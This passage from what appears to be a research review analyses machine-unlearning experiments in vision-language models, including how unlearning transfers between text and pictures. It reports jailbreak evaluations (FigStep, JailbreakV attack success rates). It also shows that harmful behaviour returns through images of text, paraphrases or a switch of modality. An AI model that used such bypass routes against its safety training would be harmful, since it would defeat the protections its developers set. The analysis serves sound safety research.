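Unlearning allows a rougher version of this experiment. Researchers train a vision-language model to stop answering harmful requests in one modality and then test it in the other. If the training carries over, both kinds of request must depend on the same store of harmful knowledge or the same output gate. Balaji and colleagues ran the experiment in both directions on LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and IDEFICS, which differ mainly in how they feed images to the language model.

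### From text to pictures

Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, had already tested whether unlearning on text carries over to pictures in LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-1.6. They trained only the language model, using a three-term loss that penalises harmful answers and rewards a fixed refusal. Balaji and colleagues later adopted the same loss. In LLaVA-1.5, training on text alone cut the success rate of one set of picture attacks from 91.0% to 8.0%. Accuracy on harmless questions about pictures stayed at about 68%, so the model could still interpret pictures.

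When given a picture of drug pipes and asked for help smuggling them onto a plane, the model correctly named the objects and then declined to give any information. This reply suggests that the model had learned to refuse but had kept at least its knowledge of what was in the picture.

For their text training, Balaji and colleagues used 1,500 harmful questions and answers from the public dataset PKU-SafeRLHF and 617 harmless questions from another, TruthfulQA. They then tested each model on 750 other written requests and on FigStep, a standard set of 500 images of written harmful requests.

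They measured attack success in two ways. Refusal matching counts an attack as successful unless the reply contains one of 28 words or phrases typical of refusals, such as "I cannot". The second measure counts an attack as successful if Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier, labels the reply unsafe. Each cell gives the percentage of successful attacks before and after unlearning.

| Model | Written requests, refusal matching | FigStep, refusal matching | FigStep, classifier |
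|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 58.0 → 2.0 | 85.6 → 0.9 | 33.8 → 0.4 |
| InstructBLIP | 88.7 → 7.4 | 96.6 → 4.4 | 12.4 → 0.0 |
| IDEFICS | 87.5 → 4.1 | 92.6 → 0.0 | 0.3 → 0.0 |

Attack success on FigStep fell below 5% in every model, on both measures. If the models had separate stores for text and pictures, there should have been little change. But FigStep is a poor test of this, because its pictures consist of writing. A model could read the words in an image and answer from the store it uses for typed questions, even if it has another store for what things look like. The pictures of objects that Chakraborty and colleagues used are a better test, although the written part of those requests can reveal bad intent by itself, as in the smuggling example.

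The IDEFICS results show that these tests may be weak evidence about capability. Before unlearning, the model refused only 7.4% of the FigStep requests, but the classifier judged only 0.3% of its replies unsafe. If the classifier was roughly right, there was almost no harmful content to remove, and unlearning replaced mostly harmless replies with refusals.

Balaji and colleagues used TruthfulQA to check whether text training had caused general damage, but the untreated models scored only between 3.0% and 10.5%, which left little room to detect a loss. They didn't report whether the text-trained models could still answer harmless questions about pictures, so the best evidence on that point is the earlier result for LLaVA-1.5.

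### From pictures to text

For the reverse direction, the training set had 1,500 attacks from JailbreakV-28K, which pairs pictures with text, and 1,500 harmless questions about pictures from VQA-v2. No existing dataset suited the cross-modal test, so Balaji and colleagues wrote 72 text-only questions, covering 12 topics from the training set in six styles each, from direct requests to fictional scenarios.

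| Model | Picture requests, refusal matching | Written requests, refusal matching | Written requests, classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 64.1 → 0.3 | 73.6 → 40.3 | 36.1 → 13.9 |
| InstructBLIP | 90.1 → 0.7 | 95.2 → 3.1 | 15.3 → 2.8 |
| IDEFICS | 76.5 → 0.0 | 100.0 → 31.9 | 31.9 → 9.7 |

All three models almost completely stopped complying with picture requests, but LLaVA and IDEFICS still failed to refuse many written ones. Balaji and colleagues conclude that unlearning transfers better from text to pictures than from pictures to text, and that the fusion mechanism determines how well it transfers. In their view, InstructBLIP couples the modalities tightly by compressing each picture into 32 vectors, while LLaVA's simple projection lets the language model process pictures and text separately.

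The comparison between models is less secure than it looks. A later experiment repeated the picture training on the language model of each system. On written requests, scored by refusal matching, LLaVA and InstructBLIP had similar results to before, at 44.4% and 2.8%, but IDEFICS fell from 31.9% to 4.2%. In that run the unlearning transferred about as well in IDEFICS as in InstructBLIP, so IDEFICS's place in the ranking depends on the run. LLaVA did worst both times, but it is the only model with its kind of fusion mechanism. The test is also so short that LLaVA's 13.9% and IDEFICS's 9.7% on the classifier correspond to only ten and seven answers.

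The two directions also use different harmful material for training and very different tests. Some of the 72 written questions are indirect or academic, such as one about materials for demolition in mining, and a model can answer them helpfully without doing harm. Refusal matching counts such an answer as a successful attack. The picture training also contained text, so it was not a purely visual lesion.

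Chakraborty and colleagues had found a similar imbalance in LLaVA-1.5. Unlearning with FigStep images lowered attack success on written requests from 48.4% to 31.6%, while unlearning with text lowered it to 3.6%. They attributed the difference to the narrower range of harms in the image dataset, and argued that the range of harms covered matters more than the modality.

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Words Before Pixels*, tested this more directly by giving LLaVA-1.5 the same harmful examples as images, as written descriptions with questions, or as images with questions. Then they asked it unsafe questions about pictures and measured how often it refused or gave an irrelevant reply. The untreated model did so 28.7% of the time. Training on 1,000 written examples raised this to 58.8%, but 1,000 examples combining an image and a question raised it only to 35.3%. Training on images alone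 raised it to 35.5% with just 341 examples. Text was therefore the most effective form of training even when the test used pictures, and the number of examples can't explain its advantage over the combined form.

That advantage disappeared in a second experiment, in which Yao and colleagues also changed the form of the harmless training examples. Text and the combined form then gave nearly identical results, 46.3% and 46.0%. Researchers who made models unlearn facts instead of harmful behaviour have even found the opposite asymmetry. An imbalance between the two directions is therefore weak evidence about how a model stores what it has learned.

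### How the two measures err

For LLaVA after picture training, refusal matching gives an attack success rate about three times as high as the classifier does. The model therefore appears to have kept much of its harmful behaviour in text when measured by refusal matching, but only a little when measured by the classifier.

Some of the difference comes from replies that are neither refusals nor answers. Balaji and colleagues print examples from a LLaVA model given a modified form of the training. The model repeated "I don't know" in a loop, or echoed the question several times. None of these replies would help an attacker, but refusal matching counts them as successful attacks because they contain no stock refusal phrase. It would also count a full set of harmful instructions as a refusal if they came with a warning, because its list of phrases includes single words such as "dangerous" and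 "illegal".

Three people labelled 175 of the same replies without knowing which model had produced them or whether it had undergone unlearning. By their judgement, unlearning reduced attack success by about 36 percentage points, so its effect on behaviour was real. Their labels also show how far to trust each automatic measure:

| Measure | Replies it flagged that people also judged unsafe | Unsafe replies it caught |
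|---|---|---|
| Refusal matching | 69% | 72% |
| Classifier | 90% | 51% |

The classifier did worse on models that had undergone unlearning, missing 74% of their unsafe replies. If the same error rates applied to LLaVA's 72 written answers, nine of the ten (13.9%) that the classifier flagged would be truly unsafe. Those nine would be only 26% of the unsafe answers, so the total would be about 35, more than the 29 that refusal matching counted. The error rates come from a mixture of models and tests, so 35 isn't an estimate of the true number, but the true rate could be higher than 13.9%.

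Yin, Bodin and colleagues (2026) had the same trouble in *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models*, where they scored replies to picture attacks with both a list of refusal phrases and a language model judge. The two methods agreed on only 43% of labels. The refusal rate was between 11% and 32% by the list, depending on the model and layer, and between 81% and 95% by the judge, partly because the judge counted polite deflections as refusals. The main effects had the same direction on both measures but differed in size.

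### Lesions to one component at a time

To find out which part of a model matters, Balaji and colleagues repeated the picture training with adapters attached to only some components. These are the attack success rates, measured by refusal matching, first for picture requests and then for written ones.

| Part trained | LLaVA | InstructBLIP | IDEFICS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1 / 73.6 | 90.1 / 95.2 | 76.5 / 100.0 |
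| Vision encoder | 59.9 / 73.6 | 26.9 / 96.1 | 50.8 / 100.0 |
| Fusion mechanism | 41.3 / 73.6 | 83.3 / 100.0 | 3.5 / 100.0 |
| Language model | 0.3 / 44.4 | 0.4 / 2.8 | 0.0 / 4.2 |
| Fusion and language model | 0.1 / 26.4 | 88.5 / 91.7 | 0.0 / 36.1 |

Training the language model made models refuse more written requests, but training the vision encoder or the fusion mechanism never did. Balaji and colleagues infer that "the harmful behavior representations reside in the language model".

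The inference doesn't follow, because retraining parts of the model that a text-only question bypasses can't affect the answer, wherever the harmful knowledge is stored. A model could have a complete second copy of that knowledge in its fusion layers, used only for pictures, and retraining those layers would still leave its answers to text-only questions unchanged. In LLaVA and IDEFICS, the scores on text-only requests are identical to the decimal place before and after retraining on both measures, as expected if the same computation ran twice.

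InstructBLIP's written answers changed slightly after fusion training, which is puzzling. The classifier judged 27.8% of them unsafe, up from 15.3%, possibly because InstructBLIP normally takes an image with every question. If the researchers supplied a blank image, it would have passed through the retrained parts.

The scores on picture requests are more informative, because those requests do pass through every component. Fusion training in IDEFICS cut attack success on pictures from 76.5% to 3.5% and left answers to written requests unchanged. Accuracy on ordinary picture questions was already low and fell only from 23.7% to 19.6%, so the model kept most of its limited ability to interpret pictures. This is a single dissociation, and it shows that researchers can suppress harmful answers to pictures without altering the layers that handle text. The training may have blocked the route from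 harmful pictures to harmful knowledge stored in the language model, or the fusion layers may have learned to send a signal that triggers a refusal, since refusing lowers the loss.

A double dissociation would also need a lesion that stops harmful answers to text but not to pictures. The text training didn't provide one, because it suppressed answers to FigStep too.

Balaji and colleagues attribute the uneven effects of fusion training to the capacity of each fusion mechanism, which they measure by how much its adapters changed. The total change was 13 for LLaVA, 60 for InstructBLIP and 162 for IDEFICS. This explanation fits IDEFICS, but LLaVA's adapters changed less than InstructBLIP's, and yet attack success on pictures fell by 36% for LLaVA and only 7% for InstructBLIP.

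The bottom row of the table shows how unlearning can mislead when it is used as a lesion. In InstructBLIP, training the language model alone almost eliminated harmful answers to pictures, but training it together with the fusion mechanism left attack success at 88.5%. The paper describes the two results as identical, which its own numbers contradict. The solution that the language model's adapters had found alone was still available when more adapters were added, so the training probably went wrong. A researcher who saw only that row might have concluded that the model had another copy of the behaviour elsewhere.

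### The case for a shared gate

The loss in these experiments also trains the model to refuse. If one mechanism controls refusal for both modalities, training on text would also make the model refuse harmful requests that use pictures, and the harmful knowledge could still be intact.

Chakraborty and colleagues provide some evidence for this in a comparison they made for another purpose. They trained LLaVA-1.5 on JailbreakV attacks without the loss term that makes harmful answers less likely, so the model learned only to refuse the attacks and to answer harmless questions normally. Attack success fell from 91.0% to 8.3% on the set of pictures mentioned earlier, almost the same as after text unlearning, and from 48.4% to 24.4% on written requests. Refusal training with pictures therefore carried over to text, at least in part, although the loss had no term aimed at removing knowledge.

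Full unlearning includes a term that pushes the model away from harmful answers. Refusal training lacks this term, which does seem to lower attack success further. When Chakraborty and colleagues trained on FigStep images, attack success on written requests fell only to 43.3% with refusal training, compared with 31.6% with full unlearning. They suggest that the term helps the model learn a refusal that generalises. The term could also damage the model's ability to write harmful answers, and the replies that loop or echo the question look more like damage than refusal.

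Work on the internal mechanism of refusal also supports a gate that both modalities use. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), researchers found a direction in the activity of text models that makes them refuse harmless instructions when added. D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, took such a direction from written prompts and used it on pictures. If $h$ is the activity of a layer and $d$ is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1, they replaced $h$ with

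$$h+\alpha\,(h\cdot d)\,d,$$

which strengthens whatever tendency to refuse is already present. The number $\alpha$ sets how strongly. In most layers of the three models they examined first, this made the models refuse unsafe pictures more often than safe ones, although the direction came from text alone.

It also made the models refuse many safe pictures, up to 96.4% of them at one layer of Gemma 3. Any picture seemed to push the activity along the refusal direction. When D'Incà and colleagues subtracted the average activity for plain images of random colours, the direction separated unsafe pictures from safe ones much better.

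A picture can therefore affect the gate without adding any information about the request. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in 22 settings of 17 open models. Adding a blank image clearly changed how readily the model refused in 17 settings. Ten became stricter and seven looser, with the largest changes exceeding 30 percentage points. Refusal changed even when the image came after the request, where it can't alter how the model processes the request's words. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the image acts on the final decision to refuse or answer.

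A picture shifts the model's activations, which could explain LLaVA's partial transfer without assuming separate stores for text and pictures. Training on pictures teaches the model to refuse when its activations have shifted in this way. Without a picture, the activations are in a different region and may trigger the new refusal less reliably.

It is unclear how much of the gate the modalities share. Yin and colleagues compared a refusal direction taken from text with the average shift that an image causes, at three layers in each of five models. The cosine between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was positive in all 15 cases but averaged only 0.35. Refusal in text may itself have several components. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) derives a separate direction from each of several sets of prompts that a model should decline, and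 breaks these directions into smaller features.

A direct test would be to disable refusal after unlearning, as Orgad and colleagues did with their pruned text models, and then try both modalities again. If harmful answers returned in both, the unlearning would mostly have taught the models to refuse while leaving the harmful capability in place. Balaji and colleagues did not run this test, nor did they briefly retrain their models to see whether harmful answers returned.

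### Requests shown as images of text

Balaji and colleagues also looked for surviving behaviour by showing the three text-trained models new images that contained harmful requests as text, in more varied styles than FigStep's. Measured by refusal matching, attack success was 69.2% for LLaVA, 57.7% for InstructBLIP and 64.4% for IDEFICS. The classifier judged 16.3%, 19.2% and 39.4% of their replies unsafe, respectively. Balaji and colleagues call the unlearning "shallow" and conclude that it changed the models' typical outputs without erasing the underlying knowledge.

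The paper describes this as the recovery of behaviour that the models had lost, but it didn't test the original models on these images, so the results don't show how much had been lost. The size of the set is also unclear. The paper reports 90 images, but only one of these six percentages corresponds to a whole number out of 90, while all six do out of 104.

The conclusion about erasure doesn't depend on a baseline, however, because a model that gives an unsafe answer after unlearning can still produce it. For IDEFICS, 39.4% is about 41 replies. The classifier had rated almost all of this model's answers to FigStep as safe even before unlearning. The annotators' labels suggest that people would also judge most of the replies the classifier flags to be unsafe.

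On its own, this result looks like half of a double dissociation, because unlearning on text stopped the models from answering typed requests but not requests in these images. Separate stores for text and images are unlikely to be the reason, since these images contain writing and FigStep's images of writing had produced almost no compliance. A gate that had learned to recognise familiar forms of harmful request but missed unfamiliar ones would explain both results. So would an intact store that some inputs could no longer reach.

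### Changed behaviour and nearly unchanged representations

Balaji and colleagues also compared the models' internal activity before and after unlearning, using a measure called centered kernel alignment (CKA). Let $X$ hold a layer's activity before training and $Y$ its activity afterwards, with one row for each of the same inputs and the average of every column subtracted. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert},$$

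where $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. A score of 1 means that the layer preserves the same pattern of similarities among the inputs.

In most cases, unlearning transferred better when activity for the untrained modality had changed more. LLaVA was the exception. Text training reduced its attack success on FigStep from 86% to 1%, but the CKA for harmful pictures was still 0.95. Balaji and colleagues interpret this as a change in the boundary between answering and refusing. On this account, LLaVA represents harmful pictures much as before, but its output layers now produce refusals from those representations.

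That would fit a shared gate well, but a high CKA score is weak evidence for it. Suppose that a layer has two uncorrelated features. One describes what a picture shows, and the other, with a ninth of the variance, determines whether the model complies. If unlearning erased the smaller feature completely, the score would be

$$\frac{9^2}{\sqrt{9^2+1^2}\times 9}=\frac{9}{\sqrt{82}}\approx 0.994.$$

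The representation would have lost the only part that mattered for compliance, but the CKA score would barely have dropped. Low scores are ambiguous too, because rescaling or duplicating features can lower them even when two networks compute the same function (*Contravariance Theory*, 2026).

The changes to the weights are consistent with the boundary account. Text training and picture training altered the adapters most in the same late layers, and the correlation between the two layer-by-layer profiles ranged from 0.55 in LLaVA to 0.71 in IDEFICS. This overlap could arise because late layers are closest to the output and both kinds of training taught the same fixed refusal, though a common store in those layers could also produce it.

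### Choosing which blocks to train

Balaji and colleagues went on to design a method, CrossInf, that tries to improve transfer by training only the parts of a model that connect the modalities. It divides the model into blocks, each consisting of one type of adapted component in one layer, and gives every block $b$ a score:

$$S^{(b)}=\sum_{i,j}\left|\,G_{\text{cross}}^{(b)}\,\bigl(C^{(b)}\bigr)^{-1}\bigl(G_f^{(b)}\bigr)^{\top}\right|_{ij}.$$

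Each row of $G_f$ summarises how strongly one harmful training example would change the block. $G_{\text{cross}}$ does the same for a few examples in the other modality, which the method uses only for scoring. The matrix $C$ adjusts for how strongly the training examples affect the block in general. A block scores highly if examples in both modalities would change it a lot. CrossInf then applies the usual unlearning loss to the highest-scoring blocks (50% of blocks in LLaVA and 30% in the other two models) and freezes the rest.

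After training on pictures with CrossInf, the attack success rate on written requests, as measured by the classifier, fell to 1.4% for LLaVA and to zero for the other models. Refusal matching shows no comparable improvement over ordinary unlearning. By that measure, the rate was higher with CrossInf for LLaVA (43.1% against 40.3%) and InstructBLIP (5.9% against 3.1%), and lower for IDEFICS (27.8% against 31.9%). Balaji and colleagues attribute LLaVA's result to harmless replies that refusal matching wrongly counts as successful attacks, and their examples of looping replies support this explanation. But the claim of near-perfect transfer then depends on the classifier, which missed most of the unsafe replies from models after unlearning.

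On the varied images of text, the classifier flagged no replies from any of the three models as unsafe, and the rates by refusal matching fell to 47.1% for LLaVA, 13.5% for InstructBLIP and 3.8% for IDEFICS. These results use the percentage of blocks that worked best for each model on this same test. With the percentages chosen for the main experiment, the refusal-matching rates would be 62.5%, 63.5% and 22.1%, and InstructBLIP would do worse than with ordinary unlearning.

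Even a clear success would be weak evidence about where harmful knowledge is located. CrossInf is designed to find blocks through which training in one modality affects the other, so better transfer after training those blocks is the expected result. The blocks could contain a shared store of the knowledge, a shared gate, or part of the machinery for writing any answer. The score also ignores sign, so a block can rank equally high whether training it in one modality would improve or worsen results in the other.

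Without a comparison against the same number of randomly chosen blocks, it isn't clear that the ranking matters, because training fewer blocks might help by itself. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) includes such a control for text models, using randomly chosen components with as many parameters as the selected ones. Yao and colleagues used a similar control when choosing which training examples to convert from pictures to text. Converting half of them, chosen by a gradient-based ranking, gave a combined score for unlearning and usefulness of 0.847, against 0.581 for a random half. But converting a random three-quarters gave 0.826, so the ranking was less essential than the first comparison suggests.

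In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) tested whether successful unlearning in text models targets the weights that hold the knowledge. They trained the models to memorise personal details of invented people and let that training change only a randomly chosen set of weights, so they knew where the details were held. They then applied standard unlearning methods and measured how well the size and direction of the changes distinguished those weights from the others, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the smaller model, the method that best suppressed email addresses scored 0.515, which means it changed the weights almost indiscriminately. When the researchers gave a different, simpler method the locations of the weights that held the details, it scored 0.915, and its model leaked the fewest addresses after retraining.

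## Unlearning facts by name and by picture

Harmful requests are hard to use for comparing modalities, because researchers rarely manage to ask for exactly the same thing in words and in a picture. Facts are easier to match. A researcher can ask where Taylor Swift was born, or show a picture of her and ask where this person was born, and both questions have the same answer. Two experiments use a fully crossed design, in which researchers unlearn facts in each modality and then test in both.

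### The same fact with a name or a picture

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?*, built the UNLINK-VL benchmark around 250 people, landmarks, films, organisations and other entities. They kept only entities that models from two families, Qwen3-VL and Llama-3.2-Vision, could recognise both by name and by picture. This matters because models often fail to learn the facts in unlearning benchmarks properly, as Kwon, Kim and colleagues point out in *Before Forgetting, Learn to Remember*. A low score after unlearning then doesn't mean that the models forgot anything.

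The facts come from Wikidata, a public database that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an answer, such as (Taylor Swift, place of birth, West Reading). GPT-4o turned each one into a question that names the subject. A second version of the question adds a picture and replaces the name with a phrase such as "the person in the image". The main test covers 11,906 facts in both versions. Liu and colleagues used one picture of each entity for unlearning and another for testing, so the results don't depend on a model's response to one particular picture.

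Both text and image unlearning use short passages that state the facts. The passages for text unlearning name the entity, while those for image unlearning are paired with a picture and refer to "the person in the picture". The two sets of passages therefore have about the same number of words but differ in how they identify their subject.

Liu and colleagues compared four methods. Gradient ascent makes the true passage less probable and has no natural stopping point. Negative preference optimization (NPO) also makes it less probable, but with a brake. It minimises

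$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+r^{\beta}\right),\qquad r=\frac{p(y)}{p_0(y)},$$

where $p(y)$ is the probability that the model now assigns to the true passage $y$, $p_0(y)$ is the probability that the original model assigned to it, and $\beta$ is a positive constant. At the start $r=1$, and NPO pushes as hard as gradient ascent. As $r$ falls, the push shrinks by the factor $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$, which approaches zero. The third method, direct preference optimization, trains the model to prefer a passage with altered facts to the true one. The fourth, refusal training, only teaches the model to answer questions about the entity with a stock reply such as "I don't know".

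### Each lesion does more harm in its own modality

Applying NPO to all of the model's weights produced the largest effects. These are Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracies in per cent, with the relative change in brackets. The last two rows cover 500 related entities that the model was supposed to remember.

| Questions | Before | After text unlearning | After image unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets, by name | 85.1 | 49.8 (−41%) | 62.9 (−26%) |
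| Targets, by picture | 82.6 | 71.0 (−14%) | 45.2 (−45%) |
| Related entities, by name | 82.3 | 67.4 (−18%) | 69.8 (−15%) |
| Related entities, by picture | 80.8 | 68.9 (−15%) | 66.1 (−18%) |

Text unlearning lowered the model's score on named targets from 85.1% to 49.8%, a relative reduction of 41%, but lowered its score on pictured targets only from 82.6% to 71.0%, or 14%. Image unlearning did more damage on pictured targets, where the score fell to 45.2%, than on named ones, where it fell to 62.9%. Together, these results meet Shallice's strict criterion for a double dissociation, because the text-unlearned model did better than the image-unlearned model on pictures and worse on names. With the intact model as a third condition, the scores also pass Dunn and Kirsner's test of reversed association, so differences in the overall severity of the damage can't explain them.

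But each lesion also lowered accuracy in the other modality. This is at most a graded double dissociation, in which each lesion harms both abilities, but one more than the other.

The results for related entities suggest that some of this shared loss had little to do with the facts the model was unlearning. After text unlearning, accuracy on picture questions fell by 11.6 points for the targets and 11.9 points for the related entities, so the apparent transfer from text to pictures could be collateral damage. Image unlearning did transfer to questions that named the entity. It lowered accuracy on them by 22.2 points for the targets and 12.5 points for the related entities, which leaves about ten points specific to the targets.

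The other methods gave similar results. Liu and colleagues ran each method with all weights free and again with adapters, which makes eight comparisons. Text unlearning never lowered picture accuracy on the targets by more than 2.6 points beyond the loss on related entities, and in four cases the related entities lost more. Image unlearning lowered name accuracy on the targets by 1.0 to 10.9 points more than on related entities. Subtracting the loss on related entities is a rough correction, because they may share facts with the targets, and some of their loss may be forgetting that spread. Liu and colleagues compare relative reductions in accuracy instead, and also find that image unlearning transfers more to text than text unlearning does to images. The reduction was smaller in the other modality by an average of 21.2 percentage points after text unlearning and 12.2 after image unlearning.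 The 32-billion-parameter version of the model showed the same asymmetry.

After text unlearning with NPO, the model answered "I don't know the exact location" when asked for Taylor Swift's birthplace using her name, but "West Reading" when asked using her picture. The neurological patient T.O.B. also knew things from pictures that he couldn't recall from names.

The replies raise the question of whether the model had lost the fact or learned to say that it didn't know it. Refusal training makes the second possibility hard to dismiss. It contains no term that makes the true answer less probable, yet it produced nearly the same pattern as NPO:

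| Full-weight training | Text unlearning: name / picture | Image unlearning: name / picture |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | 49.8 / 71.0 | 62.9 / 45.2 |
| Refusal training | 52.9 / 72.6 | 64.3 / 48.8 |

An output gate that depends partly on the modality of the question could therefore produce this graded double dissociation even if the model had lost no stored facts.

### What other questions recover

Liu and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to paraphrase every question. After image unlearning with NPO, the model answered 45.2% of the original picture questions correctly and 53.8% of the paraphrases, although the paraphrases had been slightly harder before unlearning. The two sets cover the same facts, so for at least 8.6% of the facts, or about 1,020, the model must have answered the paraphrase correctly but not the original. After text unlearning, paraphrasing the questions that used names raised accuracy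 from 49.8% to 55.6%.

Changing the modality of a question got the model to give far more of the unlearned facts than changing the wording did. After text unlearning, the model answered 71.0% of picture questions and 49.8% of the matching name questions, so it could give at least 21.2% of the facts, about 2,520, from the picture but not from the name. After image unlearning, it could give at least 17.7% from the name but not from the picture. Fact-by-fact results would show the true overlap, and whether the facts the model missed in both modalities were just the hardest ones.

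The two-step questions follow a chain of facts, for example from a person to a birthplace and then to the county it lies in. Before unlearning, the model scored lower on these than on direct questions, with 66.9% against 82.6% when tested with pictures. After image unlearning, it scored higher on two-step questions (50.7%) than on direct ones (45.2%). The order also reversed with names after text unlearning, to 53.1% on two-step questions and 49.8% on direct ones.

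If the model has to retrieve the first fact before the second, it should not do better on the whole chain than on the first step. So either the first fact survived in a form that direct questions no longer retrieved, or the model had a shortcut. Shortcuts are plausible, since someone who has forgotten which town Taylor Swift comes from can still say which country it is in. The paraphrases are better evidence that facts survived, because they require the same answer as the original questions.

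### People learned only from pictures or only from descriptions

Qwen3-VL may have learned where Taylor Swift was born from articles, from captions next to photographs, or from both, but nobody knows which. If it learned from both, it might have stored the fact twice, and the separate stores would be a product of its training data. Wen, Huang and colleagues (2025) removed this uncertainty in *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models* by inventing 100 people, who could not have appeared in any model's earlier training data.

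Each person had a name, a three-digit "favourite number" and a set of visible features such as hair colour, clothing and glasses. An image generator made 100 training pictures of each person, and a language model wrote 100 descriptions like those one might give of a friend. Wen and colleagues trained one copy of Gemma-3-4b, a small open vision-language model, to name each person from descriptions alone, and another from pictures alone. They tested with one new description and one new picture of each person.

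Both kinds of training carried over to the other modality, but not equally. In a related set of runs, models trained on descriptions correctly named everyone from new descriptions and 35% to 36% of people from pictures. Models trained on pictures correctly named everyone from new pictures and 62% to 68% of people from descriptions. Larger models learned better but had much the same gap between modalities.

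For unlearning, Wen and colleagues first tried gradient ascent, but it was hard to tune and badly damaged the model. Instead they gave every person a completely different name and continued training on the relabelled examples. They counted unlearning as successful to the extent that the model stopped giving the original name. There were four combinations:

| Learned from | Relabelled using | Loss of the original names |
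|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | Descriptions | Similar proportions lost in both modalities |
| Descriptions | Pictures | Mostly lost for pictures, much less for descriptions |
| Pictures | Pictures | Similar proportions lost in both modalities |
| Pictures | Descriptions | Mostly lost for descriptions, very little for pictures |

Unlearning carried over to the other modality when it used the one in which the model had learned the name. After unlearning in the other modality, the model still largely gave the original names when questioned in the modality in which it had learned them.

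The last row matters most for interpreting dissociations. That model had learned the names from pictures alone, so its ability to name people from descriptions must have come from picture training. After relabelling with descriptions, it no longer gave the original names for descriptions but still gave most of them for pictures. The relabelling probably added a second set of names, for descriptions, without changing the old link from pictures to names. A researcher who didn't know the model's history might have inferred that it had always kept separate sets of names for text and pictures.

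No single model in this experiment shows a double dissociation. In the picture-trained model, relabelling with descriptions separates the modalities, while relabelling with pictures affects both. In the description-trained model it's the other way round. Combining one lesion from each model would look like a convincing double dissociation, but neuropsychologists' inference assumes that the systems were alike before the damage, and these two models were trained differently. Patients and models of unknown training history could give the same false result.

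The experiment used only one test picture and one test description for each of 100 people, so a score near 50% has a standard deviation of about five percentage points. The proportional loss in the weaker modality is even less certain, because it may be based on only about 35 people whom the model could name before relabelling.

The results also don't explain those of Liu and colleagues. Models probably learn most biographical facts from text, so if the pattern Wen and colleagues found held here, text unlearning should have carried over well to pictures and image unlearning poorly to names. UNLINK-VL showed the reverse. One reason may be that "text" means different things in the two experiments. In UNLINK-VL, the name is part of the question, while for the invented people, the text describes someone's appearance and the name is the answer. Another may be that relabelling teaches the model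 a different answer, which NPO doesn't do.

### Using the favourite numbers to look for a common store

The invented people also allow a test that doesn't depend on lesions. Wen and colleagues trained one model to name people from pictures and, separately, to give each person's favourite number when told the name. The model never saw a picture together with a number. When they showed it new pictures and asked for the numbers, it was right 65% of the time, compared with 1% for guessing at random among the 100 numbers. The model could therefore use a picture to retrieve a fact it had learned only through a name, which is hard to explain if pictures have a separate store of facts.

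The same test produced a very different result when the model had learned the names from descriptions. It could name everyone from a description and give the number for 99% of names, but it answered only 11% of questions that went directly from a description to a number. Both kinds of training used text, so separate stores for text and pictures can't be the reason. The model had learned both links but usually failed to combine them. Since the model can fail this way within one modality, a failure between modalities is weak evidence for separate stores.

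### Unlearning the link and keeping the fact

Researchers disagree about what multimodal unlearning should achieve. *Null Space Constrained Contrastive Visual Forgetting for MLLM Unlearning* (2026) describes two competing definitions. Under the first, a model should forget what it knows from pictures but keep the same knowledge in text, which would be half of a double dissociation. Under the second, it should forget both.

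Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Cross-Modal Association Unlearning in Multimodal Large Reasoning Models*, tried to produce that half on purpose. They first trained models on personal profiles using both pictures and text. They then included only picture questions in the forgetting objective, leaving out text questions about the same people. In the simpler version of their method, they compared the model's internal activity just before it revealed a target fact with its activity when it gave a harmless answer. They restricted the update to directions that distinguished the two, after weakening any that overlapped with behaviour they wanted to protect. The training made the target fact less probable and, where possible, promoted an answer limited to harmless details, such as a person's clothes.

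Li and colleagues tested models that write out their reasoning before answering, so they counted how often that reasoning revealed a target fact. The rate fell from 50.3% to 7.4% in Qwen2.5-VL-3B and, on a different set of profiles, from 98.9% to 35.3% in LLaVA-1.5-7B. The models still recalled the facts when asked in text, although the LLaVA model's answers about other people got somewhat worse.

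This fits a single store of facts that the training has made inaccessible from pictures. It also fits separate stores, because the models had learned the profiles in both modalities and might have stored them twice. Li and colleagues describe their result as behavioural and do not claim to have found or erased a particular pathway.

Their own control experiment suggests that the training did something other than cut a link. They repeated the picture questions with the wrong picture or a blank one. These are the percentages of answers whose reasoning revealed a target fact:

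| Picture shown | Before unlearning | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| The target's own picture | 50.3 | 7.4 |
| A shuffled picture | 22.5 | 19.0 |
| A blank picture | 15.5 | 13.2 |

After unlearning, the model revealed less when shown the target's picture than when shown a blank one. If unlearning had merely cut the link between the picture and the fact, the model should have revealed about as much in both cases. The knowledge probably did stay in place, but the target's picture now seems to suppress the fact instead of prompting it, which requires the model to still recognize the picture.

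*PULSE* (2025), another unlearning benchmark, reports a similar imbalance from methods that were not designed to produce it. When training could change both the projection layer and the language model, accuracy fell from 78.0% to 9.6% on picture questions and from 76.8% to 35.2% on text questions. The paper suggests that such methods may only break the alignment between pictures and knowledge. "Only" is too strong, since text accuracy also fell by more than half. A simple check would be to restore the original projection layer after unlearning. If the model could then answer the picture questions again, the damage was in the connection between pictures and knowledge.

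### Separate stores or separate routes

The text lesion in UNLINK-VL is more informative than an image lesion that spares text. It lowered accuracy on named targets by 35 points, but it affected pictures of the targets no more than pictures of related entities. The model must therefore be able to process picture questions without using much of what the text lesion changed. The lesion could have changed a store of facts used only for text, a route from names to a shared store, or a gate that responds to names.

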